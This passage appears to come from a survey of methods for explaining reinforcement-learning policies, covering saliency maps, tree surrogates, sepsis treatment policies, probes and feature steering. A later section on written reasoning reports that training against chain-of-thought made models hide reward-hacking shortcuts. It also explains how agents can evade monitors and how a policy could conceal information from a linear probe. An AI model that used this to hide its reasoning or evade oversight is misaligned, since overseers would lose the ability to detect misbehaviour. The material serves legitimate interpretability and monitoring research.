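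Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations using versions of Atari games in which they could change the game itself, not just the pixels. In Breakout, the saliency map was bright around a tunnel through the bricks, which suggests the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the tunnel should stay bright wherever it is. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became dimmer on the left and brighter on the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern.

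In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the on-screen score was often as bright as the player's character, so the agent might have been using the score to keep track of its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, such as freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. The agent did worse, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The map correctly marked the score as important, but it couldn't show how the agent used it, because the map looked much the same whether a change hurt the agent's performance a lot or a little.

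The third explanation was that the agent avoids enemies by paying attention to the closest ones. People believed this because enemies near the player seemed brighter. Over 1,000 frames, Atrey and colleagues found no consistent link between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on brightness.

The Breakout result is less conclusive than the others. Atrey and colleagues measured how bright the tunnel was on the saliency map after they moved it, not whether the agent still aimed at it. An agent could aim at tunnels on both sides but rely on different pixels for each. Their general conclusion, that saliency maps are for exploring and not for explaining, still seems right. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives another reason for it, which is that saliency maps show which parts of an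 image a network uses but not how it uses them. In Rudin's example, a picture of a dog has one map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and another for "flute", and the two look almost identical.

Researchers can run similar tests on a sepsis policy. Changing the game kept every screen realistic, and to keep patient data realistic, researchers can change related measurements together. For example, to test whether a policy responds to low blood pressure, they could lower a recorded patient's systolic, diastolic and mean pressures by consistent amounts and see whether the recommended dose changes.

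### Copying a policy into a tree

A ranking leaves out how the inputs combine. A decision tree shows this directly. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which copies a network's policy into a tree as follows:

1. Let the network play and record the states it visits. In later rounds, let the latest tree play instead, so that the data includes states that the tree reaches by making mistakes.
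2. Ask the network which action it would choose in each new state, and add the answers to the data.
3. Draw a training sample from all the data so far, giving each state a weight of V(s) − min_a Q(s,a). V(s) is the total reward to expect if the network keeps control, and min_a Q(s,a) is the total after the worst possible action.
4. Fit a decision tree to the sample using a standard algorithm.
5. Repeat, then keep the best tree from all the rounds.

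The weights make the tree match the policy more closely in states where a mistake would have serious consequences. In Pong, a state has a high weight when the ball is about to get past the paddle, and a low weight when the ball has just left the paddle, because almost any move will do at that point.

Bastani and colleagues use a corridor to show why the weights matter. A prize lies behind a door near the left end, and a slightly smaller prize lies at the right end. The network walks left and goes through the door. A copy that always walks left agrees with the network everywhere except at the door, which it walks past, so it earns nothing. A copy that always walks right disagrees with the network almost everywhere but collects the smaller prize. Judged by agreement alone, the first copy is better, but VIPER's weights favour the second because it earns nearly as much as the network. This makes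 sense if the tree is going to replace the network, but a tree that always walks right is a false explanation of a network that walks left.

On Pong, with the ball and paddle described by a few numbers instead of pixels, VIPER matched the network's perfect score with a tree of 769 nodes. The same procedure without the weights needed 7,967. Even a tree of 769 nodes is hard to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that people can't work through a deep tree by themselves, although a computer can always list the conditions that led to an action. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees are also not the best possible for their size, and optimising a tree directly can improve on them.

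Bastani and colleagues also copied a policy for a simplified version of Pong into a tree of only 31 nodes. The tree played perfectly in testing, but when they used software to check every possible starting position, they found that a ball starting near the edge of the screen could make the paddle swing back and forth and miss. The original network did not have this fault. They repaired the tree with one extra rule and proved that the new version never loses. The proof covers only the tree, so the network could still have undiscovered faults.

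### What 95% fidelity means

Fidelity is usually an average over single decisions, so it can overstate how well a surrogate matches a policy over a whole trajectory. Suppose a surrogate chooses the same action as a sepsis policy 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that it matches all 13 steps of an average stay is 0.95¹³, or about 51%. To match 95% of whole stays, it would need about 99.6% fidelity at each step.

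The errors probably aren't independent, since a surrogate that is wrong about a patient at one step may well be wrong again four hours later. If all the errors fall on the same 5% of patients, the surrogate is right at every step of 95% of stays and wrong at every step of the rest. If the errors are spread so that no stay has more than one, only 35% of stays are free of errors. The first surrogate may be more dangerous, even though it is right throughout more stays, because the patients it gets wrong at every step are likely to be unusual.

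A copy can also achieve high fidelity by always predicting the most common action. If a policy withholds vasopressors in 90% of states, the rule "never give a vasopressor" has 90% fidelity. Reporting fidelity separately for each action would show that the rule fails in every state where the policy gives one. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) similarly measures how well logical rules match an agent's behaviour for particular actions.

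A simplified model that closely matches the original on familiar data may not match it on new data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small language models on sequences of brackets such as "([]){}", in which every closing bracket must match the most recent unmatched opening bracket. They simplified the numbers that a model uses to find the matching bracket, keeping only the four directions in which those numbers varied most. On bracket patterns from the training data, the simplified model made almost exactly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

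A simplification can also make a model look better than it is. In another version, Friedman and colleagues forced the model to use only the earlier bracket that it scored as most relevant. This version stayed faithful to the original on new patterns, but on sequences nested more deeply than any in training, it did slightly better than the original, which was right about 75% of the time. They also found gaps in larger models trained on Java code when they tested them on other programming languages.

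Friedman and colleagues simplified the inside of a network rather than training a separate tree, but VIPER's Pong tree had the same problem with balls near the edge. The problem is probably general, because many different rules can produce the same actions in all the training states, as "get the coin" and "run to the end" did in CoinRun. A surrogate may therefore learn a different rule than the network did.

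This is easy to test for a policy. Researchers can run the network and the surrogate on records from another hospital, or only on the sickest patients, and count how often the two disagree. They don't need to know how the patients fared, and nobody has to receive the recommended treatment.

### ReShap: 16 features without names

Qian and colleagues combine attribution with surrogates. They trained agents with three standard algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C, on two Atari games (MsPacman and RoadRunner) and on LunarLander, where the agent must land a spacecraft gently. They ran 1,000 episodes per environment and recorded every state and action. For the Atari games, a network compressed the screen images into 16 features. The researchers calculated Shapley values for these features and trained three kinds of surrogate to predict the agent's action from them. The Shapley values help to describe the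 policy but don't affect how the surrogates learn.

A decision tree was one kind of surrogate. Logistic regression, the second, calculates a weighted sum of the features for each action and picks the action with the highest probability. Linear regression uses one weighted sum to predict the action's number, then rounds it. Each surrogate then played the game itself, and its average return, as a percentage of the original agent's, was:

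| Game and algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| MsPacman, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |

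Linear regression fails because action numbers have no natural order. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. If the left and right engines are equally good choices, their average is 2, which fires the main engine. The ReShap formula for attributing the choices of a deterministic policy has a similar flaw, because its v(C) averages action numbers.

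In the DQN results for LunarLander, fidelity and performance diverged widely. The tree agreed with the agent in 78% of states but earned less than half its return, while logistic regression agreed in 73% and earned almost twice the agent's return. Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as the main measure and fidelity as secondary. That is right for choosing a policy to use, but fidelity should come first when explaining one, because a copy that earns almost twice the original's return isn't playing the same way.

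The Atari trees have a more basic problem because their inputs have no names. In one example from MsPacman, the tree checks that feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, and then chooses action 7. Qian and colleagues used a language model to put this into plain English, and it wrote that the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 exceeded its threshold while features 7 and 11 were below theirs. This only restates the rule, so a player still can't tell whether it concerns a ghost, a wall or a piece of fruit. Qian and colleagues acknowledge the problem and plan to look for meaningful features.

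LunarLander doesn't have this problem because its inputs are physical quantities. Vertical speed was the most influential input for all three algorithms, which makes sense for landing a spacecraft. One branch of the PPO tree fires the main engine when the craft is falling and its rotation is below a threshold, and a reader can judge whether that rule is sensible. But the published trees are only three levels deep, while the reported fidelity and returns are for the full trees. Each published tree simplifies a full tree that is already a copy of the policy, so its fidelity could be much lower.

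A2C is missing from the Atari rows of the table because its policies took only one action. In MsPacman, the agent chose action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states. The Shapley values were negligible because revealing an input can't change a choice that never varies, and a tree with a single leaf copied the policy perfectly. The attributions and the fidelity were both accurate, but a simple count of actions was more informative because it shows that the agent learned almost nothing. Ranking the inputs can also be misleading, since sorting 16 tiny values still puts one of them at the top. A sepsis policy that never gave anyone fluids would also have attributions of zero, although it would be dangerous.

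Qian and colleagues also tested whether people could follow the MsPacman tree for PPO. They gave 50 participants four sets of feature values, asked which action the tree would choose, and measured accuracy, response time and trust. They conclude that ReShap preserves human comprehension and trust, but the study is weak evidence for this. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree, so participants could answer every question correctly without learning anything about the network. The questions also gave values only for features 2, 4 and 12, but the published tree starts with feature 13, so participants apparently saw a different tree.

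### ORCAID: rules for continuous actions

Averaging makes more sense when the actions are real quantities, such as the force on a robot's joint. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) copies such policies into a short list of rules. It starts with states that the network visits, groups similar ones, and adds a little random noise so that the data also covers nearby states. It then records the network's action in each state and fits a tree to the results.

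An ordinary decision tree checks one input at a time, such as whether speed is below 2. An ORCAID tree can check a weighted sum of several inputs, so it needs fewer branches to follow a slanted boundary. Each leaf contains a linear formula for the action. ORCAID then merges neighbouring leaves that can share a formula. It uses the resulting rules to control the agent and retrains them on states where their actions differ from the network's.

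In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. ORCAID reduced the network's policy to two rules. In one region of states the acceleration is 0.8x + 0.4, and everywhere else it is 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9, where x is the car's position and v its velocity. These rules performed as well as the network.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested ORCAID on nine control tasks, the largest with 17 inputs and six action values. It generally earned at least as much reward as the other surrogates. Cubist, the strongest alternative, did slightly better on Half Cheetah, a running robot, but its models were consistently larger. As with ReShap, the copy that matched the policy most closely didn't always perform best, because small errors can add up over an episode and lead the agent into new states.

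Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also used the rules to look for weaknesses in the original policies. Many robots are symmetrical, so a rule that works when the robot leans left should also work, in mirror image, when it leans right. They made the agents follow mirrored rules in selected states. For a swimming robot, 61% of the attempts increased the reward, by up to 4.2%. This is good evidence that the rules are useful, because it comes from changing what the agent does, but it doesn't show that the network follows the same rules internally.

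We don't know whether people find ORCAID's rules easy to read. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues counted the numbers in each model and had six language models grade the rules on 15 questions, but left a survey of people for later work. The language models mostly rated ORCAID above ordinary trees. But Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, note that people find slanted boundaries harder to read than simple comparisons. A clinician can check "lactate above 4" at a glance, but not a weighted sum of lactate, age and heart rate.

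Deproost and colleagues avoid slanted checks by assigning each state to the nearest of several example states, each with its own linear formula. They add new examples where the original agent's value estimates for the copy's actions are lowest. A low value can mean that the copy's action was poor or that no action would have helped. For sepsis, the method might therefore add many rules for dying patients whose treatment makes little difference. VIPER's weighting is similar, but it subtracts the value of the worst action from that of the network's policy, so such patients get low weights.

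### Explain the network or replace it?

Rudin argues that for decisions with serious consequences, people should use models they can read instead of explaining networks after the fact. An explanation has to be wrong somewhere, because if it copied the network perfectly, nobody would need the network. If a surrogate is right 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and users don't know which.

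A hospital could partly address this by running the network and the surrogate side by side and withholding the explanation whenever they recommend different doses. Users who saw an explanation would then know that both models had recommended the same dose, but the models could still have arrived at it in different ways.

Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its predictions. Race contributed to this model even after accounting for age and criminal history, so ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all, apart from its correlation with age and criminal history. The race term in the linear model could have compensated for a curve that the model couldn't fit. Correlated inputs can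 cause this problem even when the simpler model has high fidelity.

Rudin also disputes that readable models perform worse, arguing that there is often no significant difference when the data consists of meaningful measurements. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but three simple rules about age and past crimes predict arrests just as well. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and being able to read the results helped the team find errors in the data. She accepts that some important decisions might require a black box, but had not come across such a case in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance.

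Most of her examples involve a single prediction, and controlling something over many steps may be harder for a simple model. On Cartpole, the pole-balancing task, Bastani and colleagues found that an existing method for learning a tree by trial and error reached a reward of only 104 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs. VIPER, which trains a tree to copy a network, reached 200 with a tree of three nodes. For Half Cheetah, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and its reward was still about 4% lower than the network's, so some policies may have no copy that is both small and accurate.

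The pole-balancing result also suggests a compromise, which is to train a network, copy it into a small tree, test the tree thoroughly and let the tree make the decisions. Its fidelity to the network then no longer matters. Rudin's position allows for this, since she accepts black boxes as a step in developing a readable model. Testing is the difficulty for sepsis, because a hospital can't try out trees on patients the way Bastani and colleagues could let theirs play thousands of games.

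### A readable policy for sepsis

Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, propose a policy that is readable and easier to evaluate. They fit a decision tree to the treatments that clinicians chose, rather than copying a network, so that each leaf contains patients whom clinicians treated similarly. Their policy gives every patient in a leaf the most common treatment there.

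A less strict version allows the k most common treatments. If clinicians chose treatments A, B and C for 50%, 30% and 20% of the patients in one leaf, the policy always chooses A when k = 1. When k = 2, it chooses A with probability 62.5% and B with 37.5%. Another version picks whichever of the k treatments had the best average outcome in that leaf.

Matsson and colleagues tried this on 11,482 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with the usual four-hour steps and 25 actions. They first checked how much accuracy they lost by using a tree to predict the clinicians' treatments. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the tree scored 86.9 and a recurrent network scored 88.1. For rheumatoid arthritis, a combination of trees scored 94.9 and the network scored 91.8. Separate trees predicted the initial treatment, whether a patient would switch treatment, and the new treatment. These results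 support Rudin's view that readable models often lose little accuracy, at least for predicting what clinicians do.

The trees also make some shortcuts obvious. When Matsson and colleagues fitted a single tree to the arthritis data, much of the tree depended on the previous treatment. A network can rely on the same shortcut, as Gross's sepsis policy did with the previous dose, but in a tree it is visible near the top.

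The policies were then compared by off-policy evaluation, with a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death. The effective sample size is roughly the number of patients whose records determine the estimate, out of about 2,300 in the test set:

| Sepsis policy | Estimated reward | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' own practice | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment (k = 1) | 74.1 | 64 |
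| Three most common treatments (k = 3) | 75.1 | 629 |
| Best average outcome among the three | 85.3 | 6.9 |
| Deep Q-learning | 89.3 | 1.7 |
| Random treatment | 97.9 | 1.6 |

Random treatment has the highest estimate, equivalent to 99% survival, but this estimate is unreliable because it depends on one or two patients. The estimate for deep Q-learning is hardly more reliable. Always giving the most common treatment corresponds to about 87% survival, compared with 86% for the clinicians. Matsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with 50 random splits of the data, and the middle half of the estimates for this policy ran from 66.8 to 82.9, so the improvement may not be real. The evidence of improvement is stronger for arthritis, where the same kind of policy had an effective sample size of 406 and its estimates were clearly separate from those for current practice.

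The main drawback of a policy made from common treatments is that it can't discover better treatments that clinicians rarely use, and it will repeat any mistake that most clinicians make. Choosing treatments by average outcome could help, but it brings back confounding if patients in the same leaf differ in unrecorded ways. A network trained by reinforcement learning might find better treatments, but we can't tell from the sepsis records whether it has, because the effective sample sizes were between 1.7 and 19.3 for the four such policies that Matsson and colleagues tested.

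## Do the features found inside a network control what it does?

Input rankings and surrogates describe a network from the outside. Researchers can also look inside it for numbers that track something people understand, such as the route an agent is about to take, and change those numbers to see whether the behaviour changes to match. Such changes redirect a puzzle-playing agent fairly reliably. The results for robots are mixed, and some features have the opposite effect from the one their names suggest.

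### Reading a concept, then changing it

A probe is a small model that reads a concept from an embedding. Most probes are linear. If h is the list of numbers that represents a state inside the network, the probe gives each possible answer k a score

score_k = w_k · h

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The highest score is the probe's answer. Researchers run the policy, label each state with the correct answer, fit the weights w_k on some of the states and test them on others. The policy itself stays the same.

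An accurate probe shows that the network contains information about a concept, but the network may have passed that information on from its inputs. The usual control is to train the same kind of probe on the raw inputs. If that probe is as accurate, the network may not have computed anything. The probe should also be small, because a large one might compute the concept itself.

Even with these controls, a probe can't tell us whether the policy uses the information. That takes an intervention. The simplest steering edit adds the probe's own weights to the embedding:

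h′ = h + w_k

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, use a more careful version, which makes the smallest change that raises the score to a target α:

h′ = h + w_k × max(0, α − w_k · h) / |w_k|²

Here |w_k|² is the sum of the squared weights. For example, if h = (2, −1) and w_k = (3, 4), the score is 2. Adding all of w_k gives (5, 3), which has a score of 27. If the target score is 12, the smallest edit adds only 0.4 of w_k, which gives (3.2, 0.6). The network then continues from the edited numbers.

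Editing a feature has to change the network's action in the way we would expect from the concept the feature is thought to represent, because almost any large edit will change the action somehow. The main control is therefore an edit of the same size in a random direction.

### A plan inside a Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent called DRC, which learned the game by trial and error without an explicit model of its rules. Its network has three layers, each of which keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them three times before each move.

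DRC solves more levels if it has extra time before its first move, which suggests that it plans. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

The researchers probed for two concepts on each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". The answers depend on what the agent goes on to do, so nobody can read them off the board. The probes read them from the 32 numbers at a square far better than similar probes could from the board itself. When the researchers drew the answers as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

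For the intervention, the researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for the correct direction to the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Edits to the last layer succeeded in 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the pushing levels, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random edits.

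The averages make the walking comparison look clearer than it is. There were only five random edits, and their success rates varied so much (a standard deviation of 38 points) that at least one must have worked in most levels. The pushing result is more convincing in the last layer, but in the first layer the gap was only 56.2% to 31.5%.

This is good evidence for two of the three conditions. The probes read future actions, and changing what they read changes how the agent solves the whole level. The evidence that DRC evaluates its plans is weaker. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the agent starts on a direct route, apparently finds it blocked and replaces it with a longer one. They also made the agent wait for five steps, and the probes' predictions of its later moves improved as it waited, as we would expect if it was refining a plan.

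Taufeeque and colleagues looked more specifically for a search that generates several plans, compares their predicted values and picks the best. They found no representation of a plan's value. They tentatively concluded that DRC doesn't search in this sense, though it might make comparisons that their probes missed.

### Readable but barely used

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested their probes on hard levels from a standard collection, where they edited one square at a time. They measured how well each probe read its concept, using the F score, and how often an edit changed the agent's action as intended:

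| What the probe reads | F score (out of 100) | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next push from a square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's next step from a square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case measure counts an edit as successful if any of the alternatives works. It is arguably the fairer measure for pushes, because the agent often does not follow an edit that would leave a box stuck against a wall.

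The probe for the next box is fairly accurate, but editing what it reads has almost no effect on the network's behaviour. A researcher who checked only the probe's accuracy would have thought they had found part of the decision.

The result for the agent's steps is puzzling, because Bush and colleagues could redirect them in nearly every level. Bush and colleagues used simple levels and edited several squares of the route at once, which probably explains much of the difference. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) give another reason in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*: the agent's own route affects its choice only when it isn't pushing a box.

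The 2025 study inspected the network's channels directly instead of using probes. A channel is one of the 32 numbers that a layer keeps for every square, so DRC's three layers have 96 channels in all. The researchers found that 59 of them map future paths. For example, a high value in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

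Setting the movement channels changed the agent's next action as intended 88.1% of the time. Setting the channels that hold the next action worked 99.7% of the time, but a high success rate is expected because these channels feed the final decision almost directly.

The researchers then worked out how the network builds a path. Certain weights extend it one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target, and negative values at obstacles cut it back. If this account is right, strengthening the extension weights should help the agent keep longer paths intact. When these weights were multiplied by 1.4, an agent trained only on 10×10 boards solved a 40×40 level. This is only one level, but it supports the explanation better than another successful edit would, because it tests the explanation on a board much larger than any in training.

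### Features in robot policies

Sokoban suits this work because each square of the board has its own place in the network. Robot policies are much less neatly organised. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Two widely studied examples are OpenVLA, which chooses each movement from a fixed list of values, and π0.5, which uses a separate network to produce smooth movements.

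These models represent more concepts than a layer has numbers, so each number mixes parts of several concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It learns a large set of directions u_i, called features, and rebuilds each embedding as a weighted sum of a few of them:

ĥ = b + Σ_i α_i u_i

The weight α_i, which is zero or positive, measures how active feature i is, and b is a constant. Training minimises |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ_i α_i, where the first term penalises errors in the rebuilt embedding and the second penalises using many features at once. Training uses no labels, so people have to name the features afterwards.

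In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) named features by a stricter standard than usual. They fixed a list of concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper about to close". A feature kept its name only if the concept was true at least 90% of the time when the feature was active, in runs not used to choose the name. On OpenVLA, some features passed this test even on a task held out from the method. Single neurons, random directions and features from an untrained copy of the network all failed.

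In OpenVLA, holding one feature at a high value while a simulated robot worked moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion concepts. The share of steps in that direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Using random directions in place of the feature barely moved the arm.

On π0.5, the same edit moved the arm along the intended axis but in the wrong direction. Holding the feature for "+x" at a high value cut the share of steps towards +x from 36% to 6%. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to how π0.5 encodes its decisions, since ordinary probes showed the same reversal. The name accurately describes when the feature is active, but an engineer who relied on it to steer the robot would send the arm the opposite way.

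Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, removed features instead. They picked features whose activity changed at recurring moments of a task, such as a grasp, and set them to zero one at a time:

| Where the feature was | Success with no edit | Selected feature removed | Random feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
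| π0.5, image and language network, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 95.8% |
| π0.5, movement network, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

The OpenVLA result is the most informative because the selected features matter, unlike the random ones. In the movement network of π0.5, almost any strongly active feature was essential. Jin and colleagues attribute this to general sensitivity, so the collapse is weak evidence of what a particular feature does.

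Jin and colleagues also found that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct embeddings almost perfectly and still lose information the policy needs. In layer 16 of OpenVLA, the rebuilt embeddings captured 99.9% of the variance in the originals, but the robot failed every task when it ran on them. Tiny errors can make OpenVLA choose a different value from its list, and the mistakes build up from step to step. For their edits, they therefore kept the original embedding and added only the difference that the edit made.

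Some edits changed how a robot did a task without making it fail. Amplifying one feature in π0.5 by 50% made a simulated arm lift a bowl about 6 cm higher, and the arm still succeeded in all 30 trials. However, that feature came from the random sample, so this result is not evidence that the selection method works. On a real robot, suppressing some features moved the arm further from the poker chips it was supposed to approach, but the researchers could not reliably choose which colour of chip it approached. They kept these edits small because a strong one might make the arm swing dangerously.

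### Replaying one task inside another

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded π0.5's embeddings during task A, then used them to replace its whole embeddings when it was given a different scene and instructions for task B. In 99.6% of cases, its movements were closer to those of task A than task B. On a real arm, the swap worked in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, while random edits of the same size worked in 1 of 48. When the researchers moved the object by 10–15 cm, the arm still went to the object's old position in all 50 runs.

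Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy stores movements as fixed coordinates in the workspace. That may be true of the layers they replaced, but those were the last two of 18 in the movement network. Hardly any computation follows them, so an arm that receives recorded embeddings there can do little except repeat the recorded movement. Without those embeddings, the same policy went to the object's new position, so it normally takes the scene into account.

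Their results on instructions are another example of information that is present but partly unused. A probe could identify the kind of instruction with over 99% accuracy. Yet when the instruction was *not* to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 runs. An empty instruction greatly lowered its success, so the policy does use the text, but the word "not" apparently has little effect.

### What a successful edit leaves open

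Removing a feature tests whether the policy needs it, while forcing it to a high value tests whether it is enough to cause the action. A feature can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose either of two features is enough to make the gripper close. Removing just one changes nothing, so a researcher might dismiss both, although removing both would stop the gripper from closing. Such backup pathways seem common in robot models. Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task they tried, depending on the model.

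Forcing a feature has the opposite weakness, because it can push the network into a condition that never occurs in normal use. The arm may then move for a reason that plays no part in its normal behaviour. It helps to make smaller edits and to check that natural variation in the feature goes with similar but smaller changes in movement. Neither method covers untested states. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, steered robots only in simulation.

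Some features have no human name. In DRC, the 2025 study found no pattern in 21 of the 96 channels. These 21 are among the 37 channels whose removal lowered the solve rate by about a tenth, so at least some unnamed features may matter. A fixed list of concepts can also be incomplete. When Ahmed and colleagues used named features to explain OpenVLA's failures, they identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases. They attributed this to phases of the task that their list didn't cover.

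### How to test a sepsis policy

As evidence for their sepsis policies, Zhao and colleagues and Tan and colleagues give embedding maps and counts of actions, which don't involve changing any value inside the network. An intervention would be especially useful for investigating the fault that Gottesman and colleagues found, where policies recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Researchers could train a probe to read the SOFA score from the policy's embedding, edit a recorded patient's embedding so that the probe reads a higher score, and see whether the recommended dose falls. If it does, and random edits of the same size have no such effect, the policy's representation of severity is helping to cause the fault. If it doesn't, something correlated with severity, such as the previous dose, may be responsible.

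The test would be weaker than its Sokoban equivalent. A probe for severity would probably succeed on the raw measurements too, because the SOFA score is calculated from such measurements. The Sokoban test avoided this problem by using the agent's own future moves as labels, but in hospital records clinicians, not the policy, chose the later treatments. A recorded patient also can't respond to a changed dose, so the edit would show only its effect on the next recommendation. A simulated benchmark such as ICU-Sepsis would let researchers observe whole trajectories, if its simplified patients are realistic enough for the question.

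### Written reasoning as a proxy

People can inspect a language-model agent's written reasoning without a probe. *CoT Monitoring*, from OpenAI, found that a second model can catch cheating on programming tasks far better when it reads this reasoning than when it sees only actions and outputs. But Macar and colleagues showed by resampling that a sentence that looks like the motive for an action may have almost no effect on it.

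A model's written reasoning also becomes a worse guide to its behaviour if training acts on that reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended, was also applied to the model's reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the main figures. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

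If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who tracked only the wording would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the process that assigned the penalty. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which makes the penalty the likely cause. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger ones.

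Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains why training can favour hidden violations. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 if it breaks a rule to finish a task and an average of 0.6 if it obeys. A monitor catches 20% of violations, and each one caught subtracts 1. Breaking the rule then earns an average of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so training favours it. If the agent learns to hide violations so that the monitor catches only 5%, the average rises to 0.95. Obeying would earn more only if the monitor caught more than 40%. Baum argues that this kind of training can also favour reasoning that makes excuses for a violation, even if nobody scores the reasoning.

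Hiding a model's reasoning from the grader may not be enough to keep the reasoning informative. In small experiments, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that penalising a model when its final answer admitted a certain kind of cheating also removed the admission from its reasoning. Google's comparison run did not show this effect, so it probably depends on what the training penalises and how strongly.

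Probes have the same weakness. In the earlier example, the probe's weights were (3, 4), so adding any multiple of (4, −3) to the embedding leaves the score unchanged, because 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0. A policy trained to keep the score low could move the information along (4, −3) and keep using it without the probe detecting it. Researchers could find the information again by fitting a new probe, as long as they didn't then train the policy against that one too.

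thezvi, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, puts the lesson as a rule: train on the outcome, and never on the signal that people use to check for misbehaviour. The rule has a cost, because *CoT Monitoring* also found that light training against such a signal can produce more capable and better-behaved agents. Developers who want that benefit need another check that has no influence on training. They also shouldn't use that check to choose among many trained policies, since picking the one with the best score favours policies that happen to fool it.

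## What can be proved about a policy when its environment has a model?

Editing a network's features shows how a policy reacts in the states researchers test. If they also have a model of the environment, which gives the probability of every next state after every action, they can calculate how the policy performs over all possible trajectories. Such calculations have exposed faults that millions of simulations missed. But the results apply only to the model, and for sepsis the available model is a rough estimate from old hospital records.

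### Turning a policy into a Markov chain

A model made of states, actions and transition probabilities is called a Markov decision process. It leaves the choice of action open. Once a policy makes that choice, only chance remains, and the model becomes a Markov chain, in which each state has one set of probabilities for the next state:

P_π(s′|s) = Σ_a π(a|s) P(s′|s,a)
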